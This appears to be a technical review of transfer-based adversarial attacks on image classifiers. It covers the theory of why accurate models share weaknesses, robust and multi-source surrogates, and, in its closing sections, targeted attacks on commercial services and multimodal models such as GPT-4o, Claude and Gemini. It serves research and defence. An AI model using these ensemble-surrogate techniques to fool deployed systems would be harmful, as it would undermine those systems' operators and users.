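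Later results mostly support Naseer and colleagues for attacks from transformers to convolutional networks. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 misclassified most of the images crafted on ViT with the ATT attack, which suggests that the two types of network share many weaknesses.

Attacks in the other direction, from convolutional networks to transformers, have improved but remain weaker. When Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the source, PGN fooled ViT much more often than iterative FGSM did, but less often than it fooled any of the three convolutional targets. *NAT* (2025) tested an attack computed on VGG-16 against 41 ImageNet networks. With one attempt per image, it fooled seven transformers 25.0% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method. The rate rose to 44.9% with ten attempts and 53.5% with forty. *Latent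 Danger Zone* (2025) reports a method that improves transfer in both directions at a budget of 16/255, but describes transfer between the two types of network as "challenging".

The source model's training can also affect transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared source models with and without adversarial training across all four source-target pairings of convolutional networks and transformers. Examples from the adversarially trained sources transferred better in every pairing, although how well they transferred still depended on the architectures.

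Transformers are still vulnerable to attacks made using other transformers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, between 91.1% and 93.4% of attacks from one vision transformer to another succeeded. The rates between convolutional networks were lower, from 72% to 82.4%, and depended more on the source network. The exact rates may not hold for ImageNet photographs, which differ from medical images. But a hospital that replaced a convolutional network with a transformer would have little reason to expect protection from an attacker who also used a transformer.

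## Why would accurate models share weaknesses?

Accurate models may share weaknesses because they rely on the same patterns in the data, and a small perturbation can alter some of those patterns. If so, higher clean accuracy can make a transfer attack easier by making the target's input gradient more like the source's, but it can also make the attack harder by putting the target's decision boundary further from the image. Theorists have proved that, in some simple settings, accurate classifiers must share a weakness. On some other tasks, adversarial examples don't transfer between accurate models.

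### Distance and alignment

Demontis and colleagues worked out what a transfer attack does when both models' losses are roughly linear around the image. Write g for the target's input gradient at that image and ĝ for the source's. The attacker has a perturbation budget ε in the ℓ2 norm and spends all of it on one step along ĝ. The target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

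where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients are identical, so cos θ is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that remains when the attacker has to use another model as the source.

To turn losses into distances, suppose the target misclassifies the image once its loss has risen by h. A white-box attacker needs a step of length r = h/‖g‖, which is the target's minimum perturbation. Substituting this into the formula shows that the transfer attack succeeds when

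$$\varepsilon \cos\theta > r$$

The comparison of white-box studies used the same condition, written as d = r/cos θ. The derivation also gives a way to measure θ, because anyone with both models can compute and compare their gradients.

As in the earlier example, a target with a larger r can still be easier to fool. An accurate target with r = 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6 fails at a budget of 2.5, while a weak one with r = 1.0 and a cosine of 0.2 doesn't fail until the budget reaches 5. The accurate model would need an r of 3 to be as safe as the weak one against this source.

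Most transfer experiments use ℓ∞ attacks, whose effect on the target depends on how often the source and target models' gradients have the same sign. An FGSM step raises the target's loss at pixels where the signs match and lowers it where they differ. If every pixel matters equally to the target and the signs match on 60% of them, then 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box effect remains. If they match on 80%, 60% remains, so a moderate increase in agreement can triple the effect of a transferred perturbation.

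Clean accuracy doesn't appear in the condition, so it can matter only through r and cos θ, neither of which has to change with it. The value of r can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. Demontis and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. The classifiers in each pair had similar test accuracy but different amounts of regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions. For each type of model, the more regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack.

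The cosine is also the same in both directions, so alignment alone can't explain the one-way transfer that Wu and colleagues found between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13. Different values of r could explain some of it. Demontis and colleagues also consider how much retraining the source on another sample of the same data changes its loss. If the loss changes a lot, an attack on the source tends to end at a peak in the loss that other models don't have.

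The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the step gets longer, so later theory also accounts for the smoothness of the models, meaning how slowly their gradients change as the image changes. *TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer between models that are well trained on clean data, and proposes reducing transfer within a group of models by making their gradients more diverse and the models smoother. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower bound on transfer from smoothness and gradient similarity.

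### How much distance can accuracy buy?

A result about random noise gives an idea of how r might grow as a model improves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider many noisy copies of one image. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the model misclassifies a share μ of the copies. If the decision boundary is flat, so that the errors fill everything on one side of it (a half-space), the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

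$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has, and μ is the probability that it exceeds r.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09 σ |
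| 0.01% | 3.72 σ |
| 0.001% | 4.26 σ |

Cutting the error rate in noise a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the boundary only 60% further away. If the cosine with the source model's gradient rose from 0.20 to 0.32 at the same time, the transfer attack would need no larger a perturbation than before. Doubling the original distance of 2.33 σ would require an error rate below two in a million.

The formula also explains why boundaries can seem surprisingly close. For CIFAR-10 images and noise with σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image. If the model misclassifies 1% of these copies and its boundary is flat, the nearest error is 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

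A curved boundary can't do much better. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary reaches this limit. The bound covers only the noisy copies, and a clean image could be further from the boundary, so Ford and colleagues also measured real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the distance to the boundary was close to the prediction for a flat one. An adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with larger distances.

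In this formula, μ is the share of noisy copies of one image that a model misclassifies. Clean error is the share of different images it misclassifies, so it should not be substituted for μ. The two can differ widely. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images reached 77.5% accuracy on test images with noise of σ = 0.15, while the ordinary network classified 95% of clean images correctly. A model can become more accurate on clean images without making fewer errors on noisy ones, in which case the formula does not predict a larger r.

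Some measured gains are bigger than the table would suggest. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction and reported its length relative to the length of the image, at the 25th percentile. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Network | Clean error | Smallest perturbation, share of image length |
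|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet | 11% | 0.39% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.020% |

On SVHN the distance grew by a factor of 3.6 as the error fell from 11% to 4.2%, while on CIFAR-10 it shrank slightly. The networks are few and differ in design, so the comparisons can't establish how much the distance changes with accuracy, but they show that the gain can be large on one dataset and absent on another. Like the correlation that Linsley and colleagues found across 283 networks, these results concern only r, not cos θ.

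### A task in which accuracy forces a shared weakness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which any sufficiently accurate classifier must be vulnerable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is ηy plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly related to the label.

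Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature then matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, the first feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak features to be more accurate than that.

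An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can exploit this by shifting every weak feature against the label. Each weak feature's mean, measured in the label's direction, falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average now gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to reverse the first feature, which is +1 or −1.

The theorem extends this to every classifier. Let δ be the clean error (not the perturbation, as in earlier formulas). If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

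$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η. Robust accuracy means accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack | Lowest possible transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 96% | 76% | 21% |
| 97% | 57% | 41% |
| 98% | 38% | 61% |
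| 99% | 19% | 81% |

The last column follows from the other two, and it is a transfer rate because the proof uses one fixed attack that works against every classifier. The attack subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves the first feature unchanged. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input have exactly the distribution that those of a −1 input had before.

Inputs whose first feature is +1 and whose weak features follow the −1 distribution can arise in two ways. Without an attack, they are the 5% of −1 inputs that have a misleading first feature. Under attack, they are the 95% of +1 inputs that have a correct first feature. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so an answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. To get above 95% clean accuracy, it must classify some of the unattacked inputs correctly, and the same answer is wrong for the attacked inputs, which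 are 19 times as common. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack.

This attack depends on the label but not on the classifier. It doesn't need a source model, since an attacker with enough labelled data can estimate the direction from the difference between the two class averages. The theorem therefore applies to transfer as well as white-box robustness. Tsipras and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion about transfer. They observe that ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on weak features, so shifting those features against the label will fool classifiers trained on independent samples.

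The theorem doesn't imply that less accurate classifiers are safe. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and keeps all of it under any perturbation budget below 1. A classifier that averages about 3,000 of the weak features has the same clean accuracy, but the attack reduces its accuracy to 5%. Below the top of the accuracy range, the theorem allows accuracy under attack to fall anywhere between these extremes.

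How much this matters for photographs depends on whether they resemble the constructed task. The conflict arises there because no robust feature predicts the label perfectly, and it would disappear if one did. Tsipras and colleagues mention a different artificial task, from Gilmer and colleagues (2018), on which even a small clean error rate means that most inputs are close to a misclassified one, and perfect clean accuracy brings perfect robustness. Tsipras and colleagues also give some evidence of the conflict in real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, starting with the pixels that correlate most with the label. Beyond a certain point, adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in their constructed task.

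### Perturbations shared by classifiers that agree

Fawzi and colleagues proved that two accurate classifiers share perturbations, whatever features those classifiers use. They assume that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator takes a list of d independent standard normal numbers, called the latent vector, and turns it into an image. In the simplest version, smooth means that moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most ct, for some constant c.

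Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share q of these pictures, and the first assigns no class to more than ½ − q of them. Then the share of pictures for which one perturbation of length at most ε changes both predictions is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\varepsilon/c)^2/2} - 2q$$

If two classifiers each misclassify 1% of clean pictures, they disagree on at most 2% of them. For ε = 2c, the formula then guarantees a shared perturbation for at least 79% of all pictures. If each classifier has an error of 5%, the guarantee drops to at least 63%. Typical pictures have a length of about √d when the generator is scaled suitably, so 2c is a small change if d is large and c is not.

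The proof again uses the isoperimetric inequality. For any class, such as "cat", the latent vectors that neither classifier labels "cat" are assumed to make up at least half of the total probability. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, nearly all of the probability lies within a short distance of any set that contains half of it. So for most pictures that both classifiers label "cat", a short step in latent space leads to a picture that neither labels "cat", and this step is the shared perturbation. The term 2q accounts for the pictures on which the classifiers disagree even before the perturbation.

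The proof relies on agreement between the models, and high accuracy is only one way to get it. Two poor classifiers that make the same mistakes also satisfy the condition. Two ImageNet networks with 75% accuracy could in principle disagree on half of all images, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. If they made many of the same errors, q would be smaller and some guarantee would remain.

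The theorem also leaves a gap between existence and attack. It proves that a shared perturbation exists but gives no method for finding it, and a step along the source's gradient may lead somewhere else. Nor does it require the new predictions to be wrong. A step from one generated picture to another may turn a cat into a dog, in which case both classifiers should change their answer. (With two accurate classifiers this is a real possibility, since they are usually right about generated pictures.)

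These perturbations are also much larger than the ones attackers need. From the related bound for a single classifier, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of CIFAR-10 images should have a perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. About 0.02% was enough to fool the ordinary networks in the table above. The theorem allows such small perturbations but doesn't explain them, and it can't explain why different networks would share them.

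### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that photographs contain many patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well, and that small perturbations can reverse these patterns. Training rewards a network for using anything predictive, so networks learn these patterns along with obvious ones such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

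In their definitions, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image, and the label y is again +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x')\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second for any γ ≥ 0. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task are examples, since each has a correlation of η with the label and a shift of 2η changes this correlation to −η.

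To test whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They took ordinary training images, perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and gave it that class as its label. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, received the label "cat". They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and birds:

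| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stronger test. In the random version, a perturbation might slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and Goh (2019) showed that a classifier can get a little test accuracy from this leakage. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned what the animals in the mislabelled pictures look like would get real photographs wrong, for example by calling an ordinary dog a cat. Yet the new networks reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps with real photographs.

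Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training five architectures on a fixed-rule dataset of mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. They measured how much each architecture learned by its accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers also trained the same architectures on normal data and attacked them with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. These examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the mislabelled images.

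This is good evidence that shared fragile features cause transfer, but not that clean accuracy does. The accuracy in this experiment measures how well an architecture learns from ResNet-50's perturbations, and an architecture could be excellent on ordinary images and still learn little from those perturbations. The comparison also includes only five architectures and one source. An architecture that works much like a ResNet-50 would probably do well on the mislabelled images and also be easy to fool, so the result may partly reflect similarity to the source.

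The account suggests that if fragile features are useful, a network can become more accurate by using more of them, and two very accurate networks are then more likely to have many in common. But a network can also gain accuracy by using robust features better, or by learning fragile ones that the source model hasn't. The experiments don't show which of these happens as clean accuracy rises from, say, 75% to 85% on ImageNet.

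The two kinds of feature may also not separate cleanly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and uses this to construct targeted examples that transfer well. If so, a perturbation that looks like noise to people may be a faint version of a meaningful pattern. Networks would then share weaknesses because they recognise the same objects, and there would be less reason to assume a separate set of hidden patterns.

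### Accurate models that don't share adversarial examples

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked whether accurate but vulnerable models must share adversarial examples. They first took pairs of models on MNIST and on a set of Android apps (where the task is to detect malware), and measured how far an input has to move before each model changes its prediction. For most pairs and directions, the gap between the two models' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary. This seemed to suggest that such models must share adversarial examples.

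For two neural networks on MNIST, the average distance to the source model's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of about 2 should therefore often cross both boundaries, and the attack used a perturbation of 5.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many independent directions an attacker can choose from. Under the linear approximation, if the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size r, a budget ε allows about (ε/r)² perpendicular perturbations that each reach it. A budget of five times the minimum therefore allows about 25. Between two fully connected networks on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions that fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Between two convolutional networks, only 2 of 15 did. A larger budget gives the attacker more directions,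 so at least one is more likely to work on both models.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on the data, moving inputs along the difference between the class averages fools simple models of different kinds. The attack in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues works the same way. However, Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. They concluded that adversarial examples don't necessarily transfer between two models that both have low error and low robustness.

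A small change to the task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how two accurate models can fail to share adversarial examples. Suppose η is 4/√d, model A averages only the first half of the weak features, and model B averages only the second half. Each is right 99.8% of the time. A's input gradient is zero on every feature that B uses, so cos θ is zero and an attack computed on A has no effect on B. The attack from the proof, which shifts all the weak features, would still reduce both models to 0.2% accuracy, but an attacker who follows A's gradient won't find it.

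Ordinary training probably wouldn't divide the features this way. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, gives all the weak features equal weight when it has unlimited data. Two such classifiers would have parallel gradients on these features, so attacks would transfer almost perfectly between them. Neural networks with different architectures or training methods can differ more in how they weight features. That would fit the low transfer rates between equally accurate ImageNet networks from different families, although none of these theorems applies directly to those networks.

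Nakkiran (2019) gave a different kind of counterexample. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, he constructed adversarial perturbations that deliberately don't transfer, and networks trained on images with these perturbations didn't learn to classify ordinary ones. So a network can have weaknesses that don't come from predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but also see it as support for their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones without useful features. Both conclusions can be right. An ordinary attack exploits any weakness it can find through the source model's gradient, so it may use part of its perturbation budget on flaws that only the source has. Two accurate models could then share many fragile features and still show a low transfer rate.

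## Does the advantage survive a stronger attacker?

More accurate networks often still make fewer errors than less accurate ones when the attacker chooses better source models, but most of them make many more errors than they did against weaker sources. An attacker can become stronger without seeing the target's gradients or using a larger perturbation budget, either by picking a source whose examples transfer more widely or by attacking several sources at once. A single ResNet-50 with standard training, a common source in transfer benchmarks, is a weak source by comparison.

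### Slightly robust sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used a ResNet-50 for every ImageNet source and varied only its training. One source had standard training, and the others had adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations up to a set length, which ranged from 0.01 to 5. The attacks used a budget of 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows an ℓ2 length of about 24. A source trained at length 0.1 was therefore trained to resist only perturbations less than 1/200 as long as the attacks allowed. Springer and colleagues call such networks "slightly robust".

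Their attacks were targeted, with a random wrong class for each of 1,000 validation images, and only that class counted as a success. With their best attack, the success rates in per cent were:

| Target | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNet-Large | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
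| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-50, revised version | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

CLIP learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet labels. It classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Against the standard source, CLIP and ViT look almost immune. The average success rate on the eight convolutional networks is 11 times the rate on ViT with that source, but only 1.6 times with the source trained at 1. The range of success rates across the convolutional networks also shrinks, from 63 percentage points with the standard source to 32 with the source trained at 0.1 and 20 with the source trained at 1. Much of the apparent difference between targets therefore came from the choice of source.

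Higher clean accuracy gave no visible protection here, even against the standard source. Other studies list accuracies for five of the convolutional designs, from about 71% for VGG-16 to 83% for NASNet. Across these five, the rank correlation between accuracy and the attack's success is +0.6 for the standard source, +0.3 for the source trained at 0.1 and −0.1 for the one trained at 1. Five networks are too few to draw conclusions from these correlations. The targeted scoring may also make inaccurate networks look more resistant than they are, because it counts any mistake other than the attacker's chosen one as resistance.

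To find out why slight robustness helps, Springer and colleagues perturbed 990 images so that the source's second-to-last layer responded to each as it did to one of ten other pictures. They then measured how similarly the target's second-to-last layer responded to the two images. With ViT as the target, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.07 with the standard source to 0.21 with sources trained at 0.25 or 0.5, and fell back to 0.09 at 5. They infer that a standard network shares few features with most other networks, while a slightly robust one shares many. A very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it does not change them. These results fit the idea that an ordinary attack wastes part of its budget on flaws that only the source has.

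### Do accurate targets keep their lead?

*Defense That Attacks* allows a direct check, because it lists each target's clean accuracy beside its accuracy under attack. Its 36 network designs all exist in two versions, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at 2/255. The transfer test uses a subset. Four small designs (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) supply eight sources, and eight larger designs are the targets. The attack is untargeted, with a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 images. These are the results for the targets with standard training:

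| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, standard sources | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained sources | Lowest accuracy from any of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.1% | 17.9% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 74.8% | 21.2% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% | 30.0% | 30.4% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 80.6% | 35.4% | 28.5% | 20.3% |
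| NASNet-Large | 80.6% | 35.0% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.8% | 47.8% | 35.9% | 29.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.4% | 51.5% | 47.1% | 38.9% |

Each network's accuracy under attack divided by its clean accuracy is roughly the share of its correct answers that it keeps. The rank correlation between this share and clean accuracy ranges from 0.50 to 0.90 for the four standard sources and from 0.83 to 0.92 for the four adversarially trained ones. The correlation is still 0.92 when each target is attacked from whichever of the eight sources lowers its accuracy most.

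In this experiment, the more accurate networks kept their advantage against the stronger attacker, but with only eight targets, which also differed in design, the experiment can't establish that accuracy was the cause. The protection was also modest, because EfficientNetV2-L misclassified more than half of the images it had originally classified correctly when the adversarial examples came from the source model that fooled it most often.

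Adversarial training made the source's attack stronger in 27 of the 32 pairings with these targets. Most of the exceptions pair closely related models. Standard DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while the adversarially trained version reduced it only to 12.0%. The same reversal occurs in attacks from EfficientNet-B0 on EfficientNet-B7 and from ViT-Tiny on ViT-B/16. Standard sources seem to share fragile features with related targets, and the attack can no longer exploit these features once adversarial training removes them from the source.

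### How robust should the source be?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, appear to contradict this. They ran nine attacks against 163 target models and compared ordinary sources with "defended" ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist attack. From each dataset's leaderboard they took the least robust, the median and the most robust model as sources, judged by white-box accuracy. The budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that the targets lost, averaged over the attacks:

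| Targets | Undefended sources | Least robust defended source | Median defended source | Most robust defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Attacks were most effective when the source and target models were both defended or both undefended. *Defense That Attacks* reports the same pattern for defended targets, where adversarially trained models averaged 48.1% accuracy under attack from standard sources and 13.2% under attack from adversarially trained ones. The two studies' results differ for undefended targets, because defended sources were much weaker against them here.

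Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether the source model's degree of robustness matters. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, divided them into ten groups, drew one model from each group and used each to attack all the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the source model's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5, so they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor.

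Both findings can hold because they concern different comparisons. *Defense That Attacks* compares sources without adversarial training to sources with a little of it. The ten CIFAR-10 sources all come from a leaderboard for robustness to perturbations of 8/255, so they may all lie past the point where more robustness improves transfer. In the ResNet-50 experiments, transfer to ordinary networks rose and then fell as the source became more robust, and a correlation coefficient can miss a curve of that shape. Also, with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

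The same curve probably explains the disagreement about undefended targets. The sources in *Defense That Attacks* were trained at 2/255 and the attack used eight times that budget, whereas Fenaux and colleagues attacked networks at about the budget their makers had prepared them for. The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, support this explanation. LGV continues training the source at a high learning rate before attacking it, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect makes the source less robust. With LGV, the most robust CIFAR-10 source lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 89.5 points, compared with at most 26.8 points with the other attacks.

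### Many sources at once

An attacker who doesn't know which source is best can use many. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (a different Liu from the first author of ARES-Bench), built targeted examples on random sets of 1 to 64 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers. The seven targets included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, the budget was 8/255, and the test used 100 images and five target classes. The success rate followed

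$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where T is the number of sources. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points. According to Liu and colleagues, α is the same for targets of the same architecture once the target class is fixed, while C also varies with other details.

If that is right, the gap between two targets with the same α but different C stays the same as the attacker adds sources. The attacker can offset the safer target's lead by multiplying the number of sources by exp(ΔC/α), using natural logarithms. For example, if each doubling adds 10 points and one target starts 10 points safer, doubling the sources offsets its lead. The law must eventually break down, since no rate can exceed 100%.

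A simple model shows why extra sources help. Suppose each network's gradient has one part that all networks share and a private part that is perpendicular to everyone else's. Scale the gradients to equal length and let c be the cosine between any two of them. Averaging T gradients keeps the shared part and shrinks the private ones, so the cosine between the average and the gradient of a new target is

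$$\cos\theta = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/T}}$$

The cosine with the target equals c with one source and approaches √c with very many. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured an average cosine of about 0.006 between the gradients of three or four sources. If c is 0.006, the cosine with the target would be 0.012 with four sources, 0.025 with twenty and 0.077 in the limit. With twenty sources, the attacker could fool targets whose minimum perturbation is about four times as large as with one.

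Real gradients don't divide this neatly, and an iterative attack recomputes them at every step. Still, the model predicts that each additional source helps the attacker less than the one before. It also predicts that against a very large set of sources, the target's resistance depends only on its minimum perturbation and how much of its gradient it shares with other networks.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of attacker at 16/255 with up to 20 convolutional sources. They used 1,000 images that every model classified correctly, so these percentages are true transfer rates:

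| Attack | Sources per step | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 4 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 20 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| PGN | 4 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| PGN | 20 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 93.2 |

With four sources and the momentum attack, the two transformers lead the two convolutional networks by 37 points. With twenty sources and PGN, the lead falls to less than 5 points, even though none of those sources is a transformer. The transformers still do better in relative terms, classifying about 6% of the images correctly compared with about 1% for the convolutional networks, but both figures are too low to be acceptable to an operator.

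The number of source models mattered more than their variety. The momentum attack fooled ViT-B 45.4% of the time with four VGG networks, 59.2% with four models of different designs, and 85.5% with twenty models. When Yang and colleagues used a changing random selection of four from the twenty, the rate was still 77.3%, so an attacker does not need to compute all twenty gradients at every step. Gains slowed once the pool exceeded about twenty models.

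### Commercial and multimodal systems

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the first large test on commercial services, gave the attacker much weaker tools. It sent adversarial images to four image-recognition platforms, using 180 combinations of source network, training method and attack, with 200 images for each. The source networks were ResNet, VGG and Inception models. The platforms return several labels from their own vocabularies, so the study compiled a list of acceptable answers for each class and counted an error only if none of them appeared.

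With randomly chosen settings, the services misclassified 6% to 23% of the adversarial images. Choosing the one-step FGSM attack raised the rate by 7.3 points. Mao and colleagues noted that a more accurate service can be less robust, but four services are too few to establish a trend. Adversarial images transferred about equally well from all source architectures, whereas in laboratory tests by Su and colleagues they transferred clearly best from VGG.

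Later researchers turned to multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP image encoders as sources and claimed a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. At a budget of 16/255, this holds for three of the five objects they tried to insert:

| Object | Success on GPT-4o at 8/255 | Success on GPT-4o at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
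| Bird | 56% | 97% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |

The averages are 47% and 86%. At the larger budget, the average was 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

An attack succeeded in this test if the system's description mentioned the inserted object. This criterion is generous because the perturbations looked more like the object as the number of sources grew. Liu and colleagues say that at 16/255 and above, the task degenerates into image generation. A system that reports a faint cat in such a picture may be describing the image accurately.

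Some attacks on the same generation of systems need only one source model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, using examples from ALBEF, an open image-and-text model. These attacks only had to make the caption fit the picture less well, so their success rates aren't comparable with those for the targeted attacks.

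*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) has the best recent comparison of old and new systems. It tests two targeted attacks and counts an attempt as a success only if its similarity score is above 0.8. M-Attack uses three CLIP source models by default, and the newer PRAF-Attack uses five source models, two of which are not CLIP models.

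| System | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
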